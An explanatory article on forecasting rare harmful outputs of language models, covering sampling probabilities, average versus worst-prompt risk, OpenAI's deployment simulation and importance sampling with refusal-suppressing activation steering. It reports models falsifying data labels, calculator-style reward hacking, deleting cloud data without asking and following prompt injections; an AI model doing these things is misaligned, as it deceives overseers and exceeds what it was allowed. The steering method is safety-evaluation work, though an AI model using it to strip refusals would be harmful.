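# Predicting rare harmful behavior from a base model's tail probabilities rather than its average rates

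## What are base models, post-training and tail estimates?

Tail-risk estimation for language models is the study of harmful outputs that a model produces very rarely, perhaps once in a hundred thousand samples or in response to one prompt in a million. Ordinary safety tests miss most of these outputs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts test sets of hundreds or thousands of prompts with the billions that deployed models process every day. The field borrows its mathematics from older ones such as statistical physics, but *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the analysis of rare events in these models as "still in its infancy".

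Most of this research measures a finished assistant. It is much less settled whether rare outputs are already informative in a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to be helpful or safe.

### How a model turns probabilities into text

A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for". In its simplified example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. If the program draws "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

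The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the steps. "All the" therefore has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, and in general, for a prompt x and an output y of L tokens,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1}).

Any particular long text is very improbable by this measure. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.00003, although nothing in such a text would look unusual. Safety researchers therefore usually care about the probability of a set of outputs, such as all answers that contain working instructions for a poison, rather than the probability of one exact wording. The probability of the set is the sum of the probabilities of its members. Nobody can compute that sum directly, so researchers have to estimate it from samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and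 colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, whose vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs only ten tokens long.

The result depends on a setting called temperature. Inside the model each token first receives a raw score, the logit. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that they add up to one. Temperature, written τ, divides the scores beforehand:

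p(token i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ).

At temperature τ = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, τ = 0.5 raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and lowers "that" from 0.08 to 0.02, while τ = 100 makes all four words about equally likely. At τ = 0.1, "all" reaches 0.95 and "that" rounds to zero. The exact probability of "that" is still positive, because an exponential never reaches zero, and the listed logits put it at about four in a hundred million. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 therefore turns an 8% event into one that is unlikely to appear in a million draws, so a rare-event probability means little without the temperature.

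Developers lower the temperature to keep odd tokens from spoiling sentences. Each token in the tail of the distribution is improbable, but there are so many that together they come up often enough to cause problems. Greedy decoding is the extreme case, always taking the most probable token and so returning the same text every time for a given prompt. Other common settings discard the least likely tokens before each draw, which can make some outputs impossible.

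### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, largely from the web. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over the text. The result is a *base model*, which has been trained only to continue text. In one of the failures that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce from early work with GPT, the model was told to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and instead wrote a similar instruction about the theory of gravity. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that base models also repeat the patterns in their training text, including toxic and false ones.

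A model can do badly on a handful of strange inputs and hardly change a loss averaged over billions of tokens. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives this averaging as the reason models can produce highly undesirable outputs on a small subset of rare inputs.

*Post-training* is everything that comes afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant or agent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the subject, divides it into three parts:

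- Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on a collection of instructions with good responses. The loss counts only the response. Some of the examples are refusals, for instance to a request for a stranger's social security number.
- Preference fine-tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, so the model also gets a signal about what to avoid. Often a second network, the reward model, learns to predict people's preferences and supplies the score.
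- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The model writes attempts, correct ones earn a reward, and training makes attempts like them more probable.

All three change the same next-token probabilities, and none of them reduces an output's probability to zero. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* describes alignment as making undesirable responses atypical and pushing them toward the tails of the output distribution. A well-trained assistant refuses the request for the social security number because refusals now take up nearly all of the probability. The remaining probability of compliance may or may not be small enough to ignore. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that, with enough repeated sampling, safety-trained assistants comply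 with many requests that they refuse at first.

The term "base model" has different meanings in different papers. Yang and colleagues use it for the fixed model whose rare outputs they want to measure. They are interested in agents, and state that this model need not be one from before post-training. Other papers usually call the model being measured the *target model*. In the Olmo 3 family of open models, the "shared base" from which the released variants branch has already been through one round of supervised fine-tuning. Jones and colleagues tested two Claude models alongside what they call the corresponding base models. They use the term in its ordinary sense of a model before post-training, which is the sense that matters for forecasting.

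### Elicitation probability, average rate and worst-prompt risk

The *elicitation probability* of a prompt is the chance that a single sampled output shows a given behavior, as decided by a judge (a classifier or another language model). Jones and colleagues write this as the probability that B(o) = 1, where o is an output sampled from the model's distribution for that prompt and B(o) = 1 when o shows the behavior. Angell and colleagues call the same quantity query-risk. Each output gives only a yes or a no, but the elicitation probability is continuous, so two prompts that have produced only refusals so far can differ in it by a factor of a million.

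An *average rate*, such as mean toxicity or the share of attacks that succeed, summarizes behavior across a whole set of prompts. The *worst-prompt risk*, which Jones and colleagues call worst-query risk, is the largest elicitation probability among n prompts drawn from a stated distribution. Two hypothetical models show how much the two measures can differ. In Model A, every prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.0005. In Model B, one prompt in a thousand has an elicitation probability of 0.5, and the rest have probabilities small enough to treat as zero.

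| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Worst-prompt risk, 100 prompts | 0.0005 | 0 in about nine draws out of ten, otherwise 0.5 |
| Worst-prompt risk, 10,000 prompts | 0.0005 | 0.5, almost without exception |

The averages are identical, but the risk on the worst prompts differs by a factor of a thousand, which only a large set of prompts reveals. The table also shows that worst-prompt risk depends partly on chance, since another hundred prompts may have a different maximum, and that the figure can't be interpreted without knowing n and the distribution the prompts were drawn from.

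A *tail estimate* is an estimate of either a probability too small to measure by ordinary sampling, such as Model A's, or the highest elicitation probabilities among many prompts, such as Model B's.

### Rare outputs and rare prompts

Model A gives a harmful answer to any prompt about once in a couple of thousand tries on average. Model B's harmful answers are confined to rare prompts, which draw one about half the time, so most users could repeat their questions forever without getting one.

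Sampling the same prompt more times helps find the first model's failures, while finding the second's requires more prompts. Angell and colleagues argue that safety testing has mostly collected varied or adversarial prompts and drawn one or a few outputs from each. Greedy decoding is the extreme case because it returns only the model's most predictable answer. It can expose a prompt that reliably draws the behavior, but it will never produce an answer that has a one-in-two-thousand chance of appearing.

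Real models mix the two. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword each of several harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer with a probability of about 1.3 in ten million. For the most dangerous of the 25 rewordings, the estimate was 0.28, about two million times higher. The exact ratio deserves little weight because their check used 10,000 plain samples, far too few to confirm the lower figure. But a slight change in wording can clearly change the risk, so the elicitation probability for one wording is a poor predictor of the probability for similar wordings.

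### Why scale matters

Suppose a model receives a million queries, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output. The expected number of harmful outputs is 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

The expected number of harmful outputs is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. Angell and colleagues equate them in a footnote, using an approximation that holds only when the expected number is well below one. It works at a hundred thousand queries, where the expected number is 0.1 and the chance of at least one harmful output is 9.5%. At ten million queries, the expected number is 10 and the chance is above 99.99%. When prompts differ in risk, the chance of at least one harmful output is one minus the product of the prompts' individual chances of a harmless answer. Jones and colleagues call this the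 aggregate risk, and they found that it can be high even when no single prompt has a high elicitation probability.

A million queries is few for a widely used chatbot. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. OpenAI has since reported more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). If every message carried a one-in-a-million risk of a harmful output, 2.5 billion messages would produce 2,500 harmful outputs a day, or one every 35 seconds. But not every message carries that risk. About a tenth involve tutoring, for instance, and a request for help with fractions has nothing to do with a danger like nerve gas. For a given danger, n should count only the prompts that are at least loosely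 related to it, a smaller number that outsiders rarely know.

A thousand harmless outputs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about three in a thousand. To have a 95% chance of seeing one case of a one-in-a-million behavior, a tester needs about three million samples, and a judge has to read them all. *Naive sampling*, which means drawing outputs from the model and counting the harmful ones, therefore quickly becomes impractical as behaviors get rarer. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) reports a reference value of 1.24 in a hundred thousand for toxic stories from a model of only 33 million parameters. That estimate took 1,048,576 samples, which implies 13 toxic stories.

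Researchers have several ways to estimate the probability of rare behavior without drawing a very large number of samples. Importance sampling draws from a more harm-prone model and corrects the estimate for the difference between the models. Other methods sample in stages, interpolate between two models, or use a model's internal activations. Researchers can also use extreme-value statistics to extrapolate from the worst prompts in a small sample.

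### Why ask before post-training?

If tail estimates work on a base model, the question is whether they predict the finished assistant's worst behavior, and whether they predict it better than the base model's average rates do. Average rates, such as mean toxicity, take far less effort to obtain, so a tail estimate is worth the extra effort only if it adds something they don't show.

Developers have good reason to want the answer early, because post-training takes much more computing than the final runs alone. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that experiments, failed attempts and comparisons made up more than 91% of the computing in every post-training stage of Olmo 3, so each hour that went into the finished model had at least ten others behind it. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the final post-training runs took about 97,000 GPU hours,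 compared with 1.12 million for the shared base model.

If developers discover a risk only after post-training, they have to repeat some of that work. If they were warned by tests on the base model, they could still change the fine-tuning data, the rewards or the choice of base model first. But post-training is meant to change the probabilities of harmful behavior, so an early forecast is useful only if post-training partly preserves the base model's ranking of which prompts and behaviors are most likely to go wrong.

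## What does an average harm rate fail to show?

An average rate doesn't show which prompts produced the harmful outputs, which is why Models A and B looked identical by that measure. Repeated sampling can distinguish such models. For example, two models could both have an average rate of 1% on the same 1,000 prompts. In the uniform model, every prompt has an elicitation probability of 1%. In the concentrated model, ten prompts produce a harmful output every time and the other 990 never do.

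| | Uniform model | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 1% | 1% |
| Worst-prompt risk over the 1,000 prompts | 1% | 100% |
| Prompts expected to fail in a run of one sample each | 10 | 10 |
| Prompts expected to fail in both of two such runs | 0.1 | 10 |
| Share of prompts expected to fail at least once in 100 samples | 63% | 1% |

One sample per prompt is not enough to distinguish the models. The concentrated model gives exactly ten harmful outputs, and the uniform model usually gives between four and sixteen, so a count of ten fits both. A second run distinguishes them, because the concentrated model fails on the same ten prompts again, while the uniform model will probably not fail twice on any prompt.

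The 63% is each prompt's chance of failing at least once in 100 samples, 1 − 0.99^100. When prompts differ, the expected share that fail is the average of their individual chances. For a given average rate, this share is largest when all prompts carry the same risk, because fewer failures are repeats on the same prompt. It is smallest when each prompt fails either always or never. The two models are these two extremes. If a tester knows only that the average rate is 1%, the expected share of prompts that fail within 100 samples could be anywhere from 1% to 63%, and the worst-prompt risk anywhere from 1% to 100%.

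The two models also need different fixes. A developer could repair the concentrated model by dealing with ten prompts, but if one of them became popular first, the harm rate in actual use would rise far above 1%. The uniform model has no especially dangerous prompt for users to share or the developer to block, but a user who keeps retrying any prompt has an even chance of getting a harmful answer within 69 tries.

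### How much can a clean test rule out?

The limit of about three in a thousand after a thousand harmless outputs is one case of a general rule. If a behavior has probability p, the chance of n independent samples without a single case is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that a clean test leaves open at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If none of n independently sampled answers is harmful, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of harm is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred harmless answers therefore rule out only probabilities above about 3%, and 10,000 rule out those above about 0.03%. Angell and colleagues note that some safety evaluations already draw hundreds of samples per prompt, but 300 harmless answers are still consistent with a failure rate of 1%.

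A thousand clean samples from one prompt put an upper limit only on that prompt's elicitation probability. If the tester instead draws one sample from each of a thousand prompts and all are clean, the result limits the average over the distribution the prompts came from, and up to three in a thousand prompts from that distribution could still produce harmful output every time. To lower the limit to one in a million for each of the thousand prompts, the tester would need about three billion clean samples in total.

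Even a test that finds a few failures gives only a rough estimate of their rate. The expected number of hits falls in proportion to the behavior's rate, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. If the behavior occurs at rate p, N samples should contain about Np hits, and the relative standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(Np). Ten harmful outputs in 10,000 samples give an estimated rate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the rate takes about 100 hits, or 100 million samples for a one-in-a-million behavior.

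OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task given by the outside evaluator Apollo Research. If Apollo had run the task only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels. The card's figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol comes from only 100 runs, which were enough to detect the behavior because that model falsified labels in 36 of them.

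### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues tested how much evaluators miss when they sample only one answer per prompt. They took 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse, such as one for help writing an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. None contained a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's refusals). Five safety-trained models answered each request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. A small model fine-tuned as a judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful.

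| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B has only one harmful answer in the first column, but it went on to answer 56 of the 313 requests harmfully at least once. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have the same greedy score but end up ten percentage points apart.

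In the second column, a request that drew one harmful answer in 10,000 counts the same as one that drew 5,000. The two columns differ in decoding method as well as in the number of answers, so some of the gap would probably appear with a single sample at temperature 1. Some of the harmful answers are mild. In one that scored 0.75, Llama-3.1-8B warned that forging a passport is illegal and then listed general steps "for educational purposes". With so many answers per request, even an occasional mistake by the judge could add to the count. Conversely, a request with no harmful answer in 10,000 may still have an elicitation probability of up to 0.03%.

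Which of two models looks safer can depend on the number of samples. Angell and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B (evidently misprinted once as Llama-3.2-8B) gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after about 1,000 samples per request. The uniform and concentrated models show how this can happen. Suppose the concentrated model had twenty bad prompts instead of ten. With one sample per prompt, it would look twice as dangerous as the uniform model, at 2% against 1%. By the third sample, the uniform model would have failed on about 3% of the prompts and the concentrated model still on 2%. Many slightly risky prompts can outweigh a few very risky ones as the number of samples grows, so it makes little sense to call one model safer without giving that number.

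Developers have begun to publish figures of this kind. OpenAI reports how often GPT-6 Astra follows prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds is 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

All five models in the StrongREJECT experiment had been post-trained, so the results can't show whether the same requests were already the riskiest in the base models. The experiment also took a lot of compute, at 3.13 million answers per model, so Angell and colleagues then estimated the same probabilities by importance sampling.

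### Deployment simulation

The most developed average-rate method uses real conversations instead of a benchmark. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI forecasts a new model's behavior from the previous model's traffic. The researchers draw a uniform sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next answer. GPT-5 Thinking then grades the answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tools. The forecast is the share of answers it flags. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

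OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models. Across 60 combinations of misbehavior and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5.

Williams and colleagues compared these forecasts with an older test made up of difficult prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. When the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 of 13 cases, and the older test in 7. For extremist content, the older test gave a failure rate of 0.0% for all four models, although the rate in real traffic rose from about 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 answers between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

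For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than simply assuming that every rate would stay where it had been for the previous model, though it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering could reduce.

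The limit on rare behavior is harder to remove. OpenAI states that the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. An unknown kind of misbehavior has to be more common than that to be discovered. In a sample of about 700,000 real answers, Williams and colleagues assume that their audit will detect a new behavior if it occurs at least ten times, and they allow for up to ten new behaviors at once. Under those assumptions, they can be 95% confident of catching only behaviors that occur in at least 0.00286% of answers, or one in 35,000. At that rate, the expected number of cases is 20, so even an unlucky sample is likely to contain the ten needed. The rule of three gives a limit of about one in 233,000 for the same number of answers, but it assumes that a single case would be noticed.

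A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of the simulation could choose conversations in which failures are more likely and then correct for the bias. This would still miss a danger that comes from new abilities if the old conversations never call for those abilities. Red-teamers can find rare failures by searching for prompts that break the model, but Eshra and colleagues object that this doesn't measure how likely those failures are in ordinary use.

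Sampling more conversations would lower the threshold, but it would not show whether the risk is spread evenly or concentrated in a few conversations. The method draws only one answer per conversation, so 35 cases per 100,000 could come from a small risk in nearly every conversation or from a few conversations that produce a harmful answer every time.

### Where an average is enough

The average is the right number for some purposes. The expected number of harmful outputs is the average rate times the number of queries, however the risk is distributed across prompts. If users draw their queries at random from the thousand prompts in the first example, either model will produce about 10,000 harmful outputs in a million queries. The chance of at least one harmful output in n independent queries also depends only on the average m, since it equals 1 − (1 − m)^n. For harms that add up, such as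 flattery or invented facts, an average over real traffic therefore measures what a developer most needs to know. The average is inadequate when the rate is too low to measure. It is also inadequate when people retry a prompt or share one that works, because their queries are then no longer independent draws from the usual mix.

Averages are also stable and easy to estimate. One answer per prompt is enough, and at a true rate of 1%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points with 1,000 answers and 0.03 with 100,000. The highest elicitation probability in a set, however, can depend on a single prompt. Outsiders can estimate averages too. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the mean error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In a companion post, OpenAI puts the lowest rate that this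 sample can resolve at about 0.001%, but that is a single case, which gives an order of magnitude at best.

GPT-6 Astra's release shows both the use and the limit of such a test. OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol complete the same 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' work. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's for serious misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The difference is almost four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The monitor flagged neither model at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with one such action in every 18,000 tasks.

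## How does importance sampling estimate the probability of a rare harmful output?

Importance sampling draws harmful outputs from a second model that produces them often. Suppose a target model answers a prompt harmfully once in 10,000 tries, and an altered copy of it, the proposal model, does so half the time. To estimate the target's rate from the copy's answers, a tester calculates how much less likely the target was to write each harmful answer, which is possible because both models assign an exact probability to any text. An answer that is 5,000 times less likely from the target counts as one five-thousandth of a harmful answer.

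The same calculation works for any behavior that a judge can recognize, including reward hacking, in both base models and assistants. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) applies it to single-token behaviors, with random prompts instead of random outputs.

### Deriving the estimate

For a prompt x, let p(y | x) be the target model's probability of an output y, and q(y | x) the proposal model's. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge calls y harmful and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability μ is the total probability of the harmful outputs:

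μ = Σ p(y | x) h(y) = Σ q(y | x) × [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] × h(y).

Multiplying and dividing by q changes nothing, but it turns the sum into an average over outputs from the proposal model. The ratio in brackets is the importance weight, w(y). A tester can therefore draw N outputs from the proposal and compute

estimate = (1/N) × [w(y₁)h(y₁) + … + w(y_N)h(y_N)].

Each harmful output adds its weight to a sum, and harmless outputs add zero. In the example, 500 outputs from the copy include about 250 harmful ones, each with a weight of 0.0002. The weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, which matches the true probability.

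The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals μ, as long as the proposal model gives some probability to every harmful output the target could write. This condition fails only if the tester uses a setting that discards unlikely tokens. However, a tester normally runs the test once, and an unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong in nearly every repetition.

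Importance sampling doesn't correct the judge's mistakes either. The target refuses almost every time and the copy only half the time, so each refusal has a weight of about 2, as much as 10,000 real harmful answers combined. If the judge mistakes one refusal in 500 samples for compliance, the estimate rises to about forty times the true probability.

### How much can a good proposal save?

With naive sampling, the relative standard error is about 1/√(Nμ), where μ is the true probability of a harmful output and N is the number of samples. For μ = 0.0001 and N = 500, that is about 450%. 95% of such tests find no harmful output and give an estimate of zero. The rest give an estimate of at least 0.2%, which is at least 20 times the true probability.

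The best possible proposal produces only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the target does:

q*(y | x) = p(y | x) h(y) / μ.

Every output then has a weight of exactly μ, so a single sample gives μ without error. Nobody can build this model directly, because its formula contains the unknown μ. A tester could imitate it by running the target and discarding the harmless outputs, but each harmful output would take about 10,000 tries. Yang and colleagues consider guiding each token by the chance that the text so far will end in the rare event. Before the first token, that chance is μ itself, so the guide would already have to include the value being estimated.

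A practical proposal has to produce harm often while roughly keeping the target's mix of harmful outputs. Yang and colleagues split the error into two parts that match these aims:

(relative error)² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the share of the proposal's outputs that are harmful, and D is the chi-square divergence, which measures how far the proposal's mix of harmful outputs differs from the target's. D is zero when the two mixes are the same. A proposal with r = 0.5 and D = 0 has a relative error of √(1/500), or 4.5%. Naive sampling would need about five million samples to do as well.

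### Under-coverage

A proposal that is harmful half the time can still give a poor estimate if it rarely produces the target's most common kind of harmful output. Suppose the target has two harmful ways of answering a request for a phishing email. It complies outright with probability 0.00001, and it warns that phishing is illegal and then writes the email with probability 0.00009. Suppose also that the proposal is a copy of the target whose caution a tester has suppressed. The copy complies outright half the time, but it gives a warning followed by an email only once in a million outputs.

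An outright answer has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, and a warning followed by an email has a weight of 0.00009/0.000001 = 90. The expected number of answers of the second kind in a run of 500 samples is 0.0005, so 1,999 runs out of 2,000 contain none and give an estimate of about 0.00001, a tenth of the true probability. In the remaining run, one such answer raises the estimate to 0.18, or 1,800 times the true probability, so the average over all runs is still correct.

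| Source of the samples | Harmful share | Relative standard error, 500 samples | Typical run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself (naive sampling) | 0.01% | 450% | Zero |
| A copy with the target's mix of harms | 50% | 4.5% | Within 9% of the truth |
| A copy that almost never warns first | 50% | 4,000% | A tenth of the truth |

Yang and colleagues call this problem *under-coverage*. Half of the under-covering copy's outputs are harmful, but its estimate is about nine times worse than that of naive sampling by the usual measure of error.

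The errors are usually underestimates. An unbiased estimate that can't be negative will exceed ten times the true value in at most one run in ten, because otherwise its average would be too high. There is no similar limit on how often it falls far below the true value. So a high estimate is fairly good evidence that the risk is real, but a very low one may only mean that the proposal distribution missed the usual form of the harm.

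*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* shows the effect with its small story-writing model. Using a proposal for stories that a toxicity classifier scored at 5 or more, Angell and colleagues' method came within 3.2% of the reference value. The experimenters then lowered the threshold to 3, which made the event almost seven times more common, and reused the same samples. The estimate was 1.21 in ten thousand, 58% below the reference of 2.89 in ten thousand. The proposal had learned to write very toxic stories and rarely wrote the milder ones that now made up most of the event. A safety team that broadens its definition of harm but reuses its old samples can underestimate the probability of harm in the same way.

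### Why long outputs make the weights unstable

An output's probability is a product over its tokens, so its importance weight is too:

w(y) = [p(y₁ | x)/q(y₁ | x)] × … × [p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})/q(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})].

Small differences between the proposal's and the target's token probabilities compound over a long answer. Suppose two harmful answers are each 100 tokens long, and the proposal gives every token of the first 5% more probability than the target does and every token of the second 5% less. The first answer's weight is 1/1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 0.008. The second's is 1/0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 169, which is roughly 22,000 times larger.

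A long chain of reasoning before the answer causes this difficulty, but a long prompt doesn't, because both models receive the prompt as given and only generated tokens contribute factors to the weight. Angell and colleagues tested their method on single answers from models that don't reason first. They propose extending it to reasoning models and to conversations with a simulated user, but in both cases the weight becomes a product of more factors.

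### Can a tester tell that a proposal is bad?

The most common check on a set of weights is the *effective sample size*:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

If all N weights are equal, the effective sample size is N. If 99 outputs have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 99, the effective sample size is 3.96, so the hundred outputs are about as informative as four equally weighted ones. As *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) explains, the effective sample size is closely connected to the chi-square divergence between target and proposal, which is why a low value indicates a large error.

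A high effective sample size is much less informative. In the phishing example, a typical run has about 250 harmful outputs with identical weights, so the effective sample size among them is also about 250, the maximum possible, yet the estimate is a tenth of the true probability. The standard error calculated from the run is 4.5%, the same as for the copy that covers both kinds of harm. Neither figure reveals the problem, because the answers that would reveal it are missing from the sample.

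Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that this weakness is general. For any tolerance, there is a number of samples within which the estimated variance will probably fall below it, whatever the target and proposal, even though the number needed for an accurate estimate can be arbitrarily large. They suggest instead checking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated runs, and accepting the estimate if this share is below, for example, 1%. They also give a counterexample to this check, which fails in the same way in the phishing case because the largest of 250 equal weights has a share of only 0.4%.

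Their main result gives the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate. For a rare event, it is roughly

N ≈ exp(KL(q* ‖ q)),

where q* is the ideal proposal and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q*/q) over outputs drawn from q*. For naive sampling, this formula gives 1/μ, or 10,000 samples. For the copy that matches the target's mix of harms, it gives 2. For the copy that almost never warns first, it gives about 190,000. These are orders of magnitude, and the formula is less exact when the logarithms of the weights vary widely, as they do in the last case.

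*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) uses the same threshold for rare events and notes that calculations based on variance can be far more pessimistic, because a few very rare, very large weights dominate them. The variance can be infinite even when the divergence is finite. But a tester can't calculate either quantity without knowing a good deal about the target's harmful outputs. The most direct check is to compare the importance sampling estimate with one from naive sampling, on prompts where the behavior is common enough for naive sampling to find it.

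### Steering the target toward harm

Angell and colleagues build their proposal by activation steering, which changes a model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, as it writes. They average the activations for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones, and the difference between the two averages is a direction associated with refusing. They remove part of this direction from the activations at every layer and token, so the model refuses less often. The method requires no retraining, but the tester needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

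Stronger steering produces more harm but also moves the copy further from the target, which makes the weights more variable. Two adjustments pull it back:

- Mixing: at each token, the proposal uses a blend of the steered model's probabilities and the target's. If the target's share of the blend is α, no token can contribute a factor above 1/α to the weight. This keeps the weights finite, though with α = 0.5 the limit for 100 tokens is still 2¹⁰⁰.
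- Switching: the steered model writes only the first part of the answer and the target finishes it. Tokens after the switch contribute a factor of exactly 1, so the weight depends only on the opening. This helps most if the opening largely decides whether the answer will be a refusal.

Angell and colleagues use the *cross-entropy method* to choose how strongly to steer, in what proportion to blend, and when to switch. They generate answers under many random settings, keep the harmful answers, and weight each by how likely the target was to write it. They then pick the settings that give these weighted answers the highest average log probability. This estimates the settings that minimize KL(q* ‖ q), the quantity in Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula. They do this with a tenth of the requests and use the resulting proposal for all of them. Harmful behavior that none of the random settings produced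 doesn't influence the choice.

On the 313 StrongREJECT requests, most estimates from 1,000 steered samples agreed closely with the earlier counts from 10,000 plain ones. Across the experiments, importance sampling reportedly needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than naive sampling for the same accuracy, and about 500 samples were enough for probabilities around one in ten thousand. This reduction is useful but far from the theoretical limit. At that probability, a copy that produced harmful outputs half the time, in the same proportions as the target, would need about 10,000 times fewer samples than naive sampling.

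As with the question about xenophobic attitudes, 10,000 plain samples are too few to confirm the lowest estimates. Angell and colleagues also left out requests that produced no harmful answer in those 10,000 samples. The rarest requests in the comparison are therefore ones that happened to produce a harmful answer, so their reference values are too high on average. The estimate for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion on a question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. That figure could be correct, but under-coverage could also produce an estimate that low.

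Their high estimates were more reliable. Grok-3 had reworded each of 100 requests 25 times. For each request, they chose the rewording with the highest estimated risk and drew 100 ordinary samples from the target model. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests with the original wording and to 61% with the chosen rewording. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

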